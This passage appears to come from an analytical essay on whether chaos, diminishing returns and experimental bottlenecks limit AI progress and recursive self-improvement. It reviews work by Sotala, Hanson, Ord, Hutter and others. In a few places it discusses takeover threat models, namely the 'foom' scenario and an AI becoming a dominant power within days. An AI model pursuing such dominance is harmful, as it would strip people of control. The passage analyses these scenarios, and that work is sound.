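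Mathematics still has unsolved problems after an AI gets a full score on a benchmark like Tier 4. The test leaves those problems out because the people who wrote it needed to know the answers. Mathematics does have limits, since no program can settle every mathematical question and some searches would take longer than the age of the universe, but a full score on Tier 4 doesn't show how close those limits are.

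Percentages also understate improvement near the top of a scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares a system's accuracy with the average time it works before making a mistake. When accuracy rises by 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, the system completes ten times as many tasks between mistakes. At 100% accuracy, the time before a mistake is infinite, but the system would be perfect only at the kind of task tested and might be poor at everything else.

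### Two more days every year

Progress is different when the task is to predict a chaotic system, because exponential gains in precision extend the forecast only linearly. Suppose that forecast errors double every two days, and that better instruments and methods halve the error in the starting measurement every year. By the horizon formula, each halving extends the forecast by one doubling time, or two days, so the prediction horizon grows by two days a year.

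The table starts from a horizon of ten days. In the last column, precision instead rises by the same amount each year, to two, three and then four times its present level.

| Years from now | Precision, doubling every year | Horizon | Horizon if precision rises by equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 days | 10 days |
| 1 | 2 | 12 days | 12 days |
| 2 | 4 | 14 days | 13.2 days |
| 5 | 32 | 20 days | 15.2 days |
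| 10 | 1,024 | 30 days | 16.9 days |
| 20 | about 1 million | 50 days | 18.8 days |

If precision grows exponentially, the forecast horizon lengthens steadily, even though each extra day requires a larger improvement in precision than the last. If precision starts to grow more slowly than that, perhaps because the next generation of instruments costs too much, the horizon lengthens more and more slowly.

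Steady progress ends when it reaches a physical limit, and faster technical progress would reach the same limit sooner. If no instrument can reduce the starting error below about a thousandth of its present size, the horizon in this example stops growing at 30 days, after ten years. Doubling precision every six months would extend the horizon by four days a year and reach the same 30 days after five years.

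Simulations suggest that the gains from reducing errors in a weather forecast's starting conditions begin to shrink once those errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. If forecasters could halve the errors every year, they would reach that point in a little over three years.

Whether a gain of two days a year is slow depends on how people use the forecast. If a city takes three days to evacuate, extending storm warnings from two days to four could save thousands of lives, while extending them from 20 days to 22 would hardly matter. Ord finds a similar problem in chess, where programs' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The same history can support a claim of steady or explosive progress, so anyone arguing that returns are diminishing has to explain why their scale is the one that matters.

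### How much regularity is left to find?

The forum post objecting that the argument from chaos would also rule out humans leaves open how much regularity people have yet to find. According to the post, there is no principled reason to assume that little is left, and a defender of the argument would also have to show that there is no way to avoid or control chaotic systems.

That puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it doesn't show that much regularity is left to find, either. Evidence has to come from particular fields, and one good test is to apply a new method to old data. If it predicts better, the data contained regularity that earlier methods had missed. AI weather models trained on existing records have beaten physics-based models on many measures. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams analysed the same survey and barely improved on a regression with four variables.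 A later method might do better, but this is some evidence that the survey data contained little more that could improve predictions.

Sotala considers whether greater ability still brings greater achievement among the most able people. If people were close to the ceiling, the exceptionally able should do no better than the very able. A long-running American study followed people who had shown exceptional ability when young. Within the top 1%, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter had earned a patent, compared with about 1% of the general population. In a group from the top one in 10,000, 19% had.

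These figures suggest that the benefits of ability continue well past the level of most scientists and engineers. But they are only correlations, and ambition or better schooling might explain part of the difference. They also come from areas such as technology, where there is plenty left to invent, and are weak evidence of how much ability helps in predicting elections.

Sotala also argues that human intelligence has limits unrelated to the world's predictability, such as the size of the birth canal and the energy a brain uses. It would be a coincidence if these limits stopped human intelligence just where more of it ceased to be useful. This is a good reason to expect machines to learn faster than people, but a weaker reason to expect them to get better results on every task, since some tasks may have a ceiling low enough for people to reach.

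Forecasting offers a partial test of Sotala's view. People can typically keep only about three causes and six steps in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop. Sotala expected that an AI able to track many more could predict considerably better than people can. Ten years later, the best AI forecasters have roughly matched the best human forecasters on questions about events a few months ahead, but have not clearly surpassed them.

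To show how hard it is to predict events decades ahead, Sotala quotes a thought experiment by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. If the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the 20th century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. Yet an AI that can't foresee a rare event might still predict its consequences well. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, whom Sotala cites, say there is no evidence that superforecasters could have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001. They think superforecasters could have answered questions about what followed, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban with military action.

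Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction do little to limit AI's abilities in practice, and that an AI might become a dominant power within days or weeks. The conclusion about speed is much less secure, because it rests largely on finding no minimum time for such a rise, which doesn't show that the time would be short. Sotala argues that an AI could learn a great deal from existing records instead of waiting for new events, as chess players learn from published games, and could study people through their vast number of online conversations. But he accepts that learning more physics would probably require new experiments.

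### Knowledge that comes in small pieces

Even if many regularities remain to be discovered, finding them might take a long time. In *Irreducible Detail*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the world is full of detail that no simple theory can summarise. For example, no general method breaks every code, so a codebreaker has to know many specific weaknesses. Species in an ecosystem are adapted to one another, so predicting the details of one requires knowing about many others.

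Hanson thinks intelligence itself works this way. In his view, brains and computer programs become intelligent mainly by collecting many tools, each useful for a limited range of tasks, and how they organise those tools usually matters less. If so, there may be no single discovery that suddenly makes AI far more capable. This is his main reason for doubting "foom", a scenario in which a small AI project quickly grows powerful enough to take over the world.

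Knowledge that comes in small pieces can still come quickly if many laboratories work at once. Suppose a field consists of a million separate facts, each of which takes a laboratory one day to establish. One laboratory would need about 2,700 years, but 10,000 automated laboratories would need only 100 days. The pace then depends on how quickly people or machines can build laboratories, which takes money, materials and time. One brilliant idea would make much less difference, unless it made laboratories cheaper.

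Language models support half of Hanson's view. A trillion tokens of text contain an estimated 11 gigabytes of structure, which suggests that the models learn mostly detail, far too much to fit into a short theory. But nobody had to build the tools one at a time, because a single general training method collected them all from text. That method makes gathering recorded detail much faster, though it can't supply detail that nobody has measured.

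Some of the systems in Hanson's examples also change when people understand them. One reader of his post distinguished systems with a constant limit on predictability from those that adapt to each new theory. Thermodynamics sets a fixed limit on detailed knowledge of a physical system, while a financial market adapts as traders exploit its patterns.

### Does AI research have to wait for experiments?

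Slow progress in other fields might matter less if AI could rapidly improve itself. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would start an "intelligence explosion".

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers examined what might prevent a singularity. His structural obstacles include an upper limit on possible intelligence, a local maximum that small improvements can't escape, and diminishing returns. With diminishing returns, for example, a 10% increase in intelligence might lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation would be better than the last, but the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. More intelligent systems also might not be better designers.

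The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of an argument against the singularity hypothesis argues that we should expect diminishing returns because people have already made the easiest discoveries. It adds that one hard-to-improve component could slow down the rest.

Experiments are an obvious candidate for that component. AI researchers usually can't tell from theory alone whether a new method will work, so they train models to find out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models. If a project takes one week of thinking and one week of waiting for results, an infinitely fast thinker only halves the total time. If that thinker also chooses better experiments and needs half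 as many, the project takes a quarter of the original time.

Cunningham and colleagues model the feedback from AI to AI research as a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. They ask whether this loop could make progress accelerate even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

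1. How much algorithms improve when research effort rises. They estimate that a 1% increase in effort eventually brings a 1% improvement.
2. How much capability rises when algorithms improve. A 1% improvement adds about 0.065 points to the index.
3. How much research effort rises with each extra point. This is the most uncertain of the three.

For the loop to sustain an acceleration, each point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that an AI model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

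At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to further improvements of about 0.6%, then 0.35%, and so on, until the effect dies out at a total of about 2.4%. Feedback would more than double the original gain, but it wouldn't keep progress accelerating. Above 15%, each improvement would be larger than the one before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold using a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, that compares the strength of feedback with the growing difficulty of research. It also warns that a system could cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without crossing it.

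The 9% figure is not a safe margin. The fourfold gain is probably too high, which would make the true average lower, but each extra point probably has a growing effect as AI takes over more of the work. Two of the model's authors call its calibration "very loose" in a note on the website of METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Extra researchers might make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but one attempt to find out how well they can do so was inconclusive.

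*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more dramatic result. Its model includes feedback from the wider economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In the simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. No real quantity would become infinite, so the result is best read as a sign that growth could become extremely fast before something outside the model slowed it.

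Experiments in AI research run on computers, so more chips allow more of them at once, and better software can reduce the computing power each one needs. A trial that tracks a drug's effects over five years can't be shortened in these ways. AI research is therefore likely to speed up more easily than medicine, although less easily than pure mathematics.

Faster AI research might not help every field equally. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter elsewhere in the economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid gains in software, games and mathematics, where results are easy to check. It might also bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while messier fields that lack good data improve slowly.

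### How fast the loop can run, and where it stops

Hutter recounts an old argument for infinite progress. Suppose that computing speed doubles after two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers do the research. The next doubling then takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite.

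Ord shows that this requires the time for each trip round the loop to shrink towards zero, which he thinks very unlikely. An AI can redesign the software around a fixed model in seconds, but a better training method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed in Hutter's example reaches 16 times its original level after three years and nine months, then grows 16-fold every year. That is still extremely fast, but the growth is only exponential, and it continues only until some other limit stops it.

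Ord lists several limits that might change the pace and end point of AI progress. Some apply to any intelligence, such as the need for experiments and the difficulty of predicting chaotic systems. Others belong to a particular technology, such as silicon chips or neural networks. Training data could also run short, because people leave much of what they know unwritten. An intelligence explosion might therefore stop well below the best performance the world allows, for reasons unrelated to chaos.

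Hutter asks whether intelligence has a maximum. He uses a definition he developed with Shane Legg, which scores an agent from 0 to 1 on how well it achieves goals, averaged over every computable environment, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI is an ideal agent that extends Solomonoff's ideal predictor by also choosing actions, and it has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but real systems could keep getting closer to it.

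On this definition, intelligence has an upper limit. Hutter notes that a very small lead near that limit might still decide who survives or holds power, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. He doubts that people are already near the limit, but he can't rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good argument that the series should end with us. This makes higher intelligence plausible, but we can't infer from an average over all environments how much better a machine would do at any particular task.

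### If nobody can copy a brain

Chaos might also limit AI by making it harder to build. One proposed route to human-level AI is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Researchers have also used this idea to estimate how much computing power human-level AI might need. The estimates that AI Impacts collected range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second, depending mainly on how much detail the simulation has to include.

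A brain emulation is practical only if the simulation can ignore details below some scale because they average out. Chaos could prevent this by amplifying disturbances in single molecules until they affect whole neurons, and then behaviour. Emulation has also had little practical success. Biologists have known the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but AI Impacts reported in 2023 that nobody had yet simulated a worm that behaved like a real one. A lack of funding may be part of the reason.

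AI Impacts concludes that people who believe in human-level AI mainly because of brain emulation should become less confident. That is reasonable, but a machine doesn't have to predict a particular brain to be as capable as one. If someone could make two identical copies of a mathematician's brain, chaos would soon make their thoughts diverge, but both could still do mathematics.

Chaos would be a more serious obstacle if thinking depended on it in a way that computers can't reproduce. AI Impacts raises the possibility that some abilities need chaos to amplify quantum effects in the brain, but offers no direct evidence that any do. If the brain needs only unpredictability, a computer can get that from a random number generator.

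Meanwhile, developers have made rapid progress without copying brains. They train neural networks on text and on problems with checkable answers, and this approach raised AI's score on FrontierMath's hardest problems from about 5% to nearly full marks in little more than a year. The difficulty of brain emulation doesn't limit the abilities that training can produce. It would matter more if training failed to produce others, such as learning continually or from very few examples, because developers might then be unable to use emulation instead.
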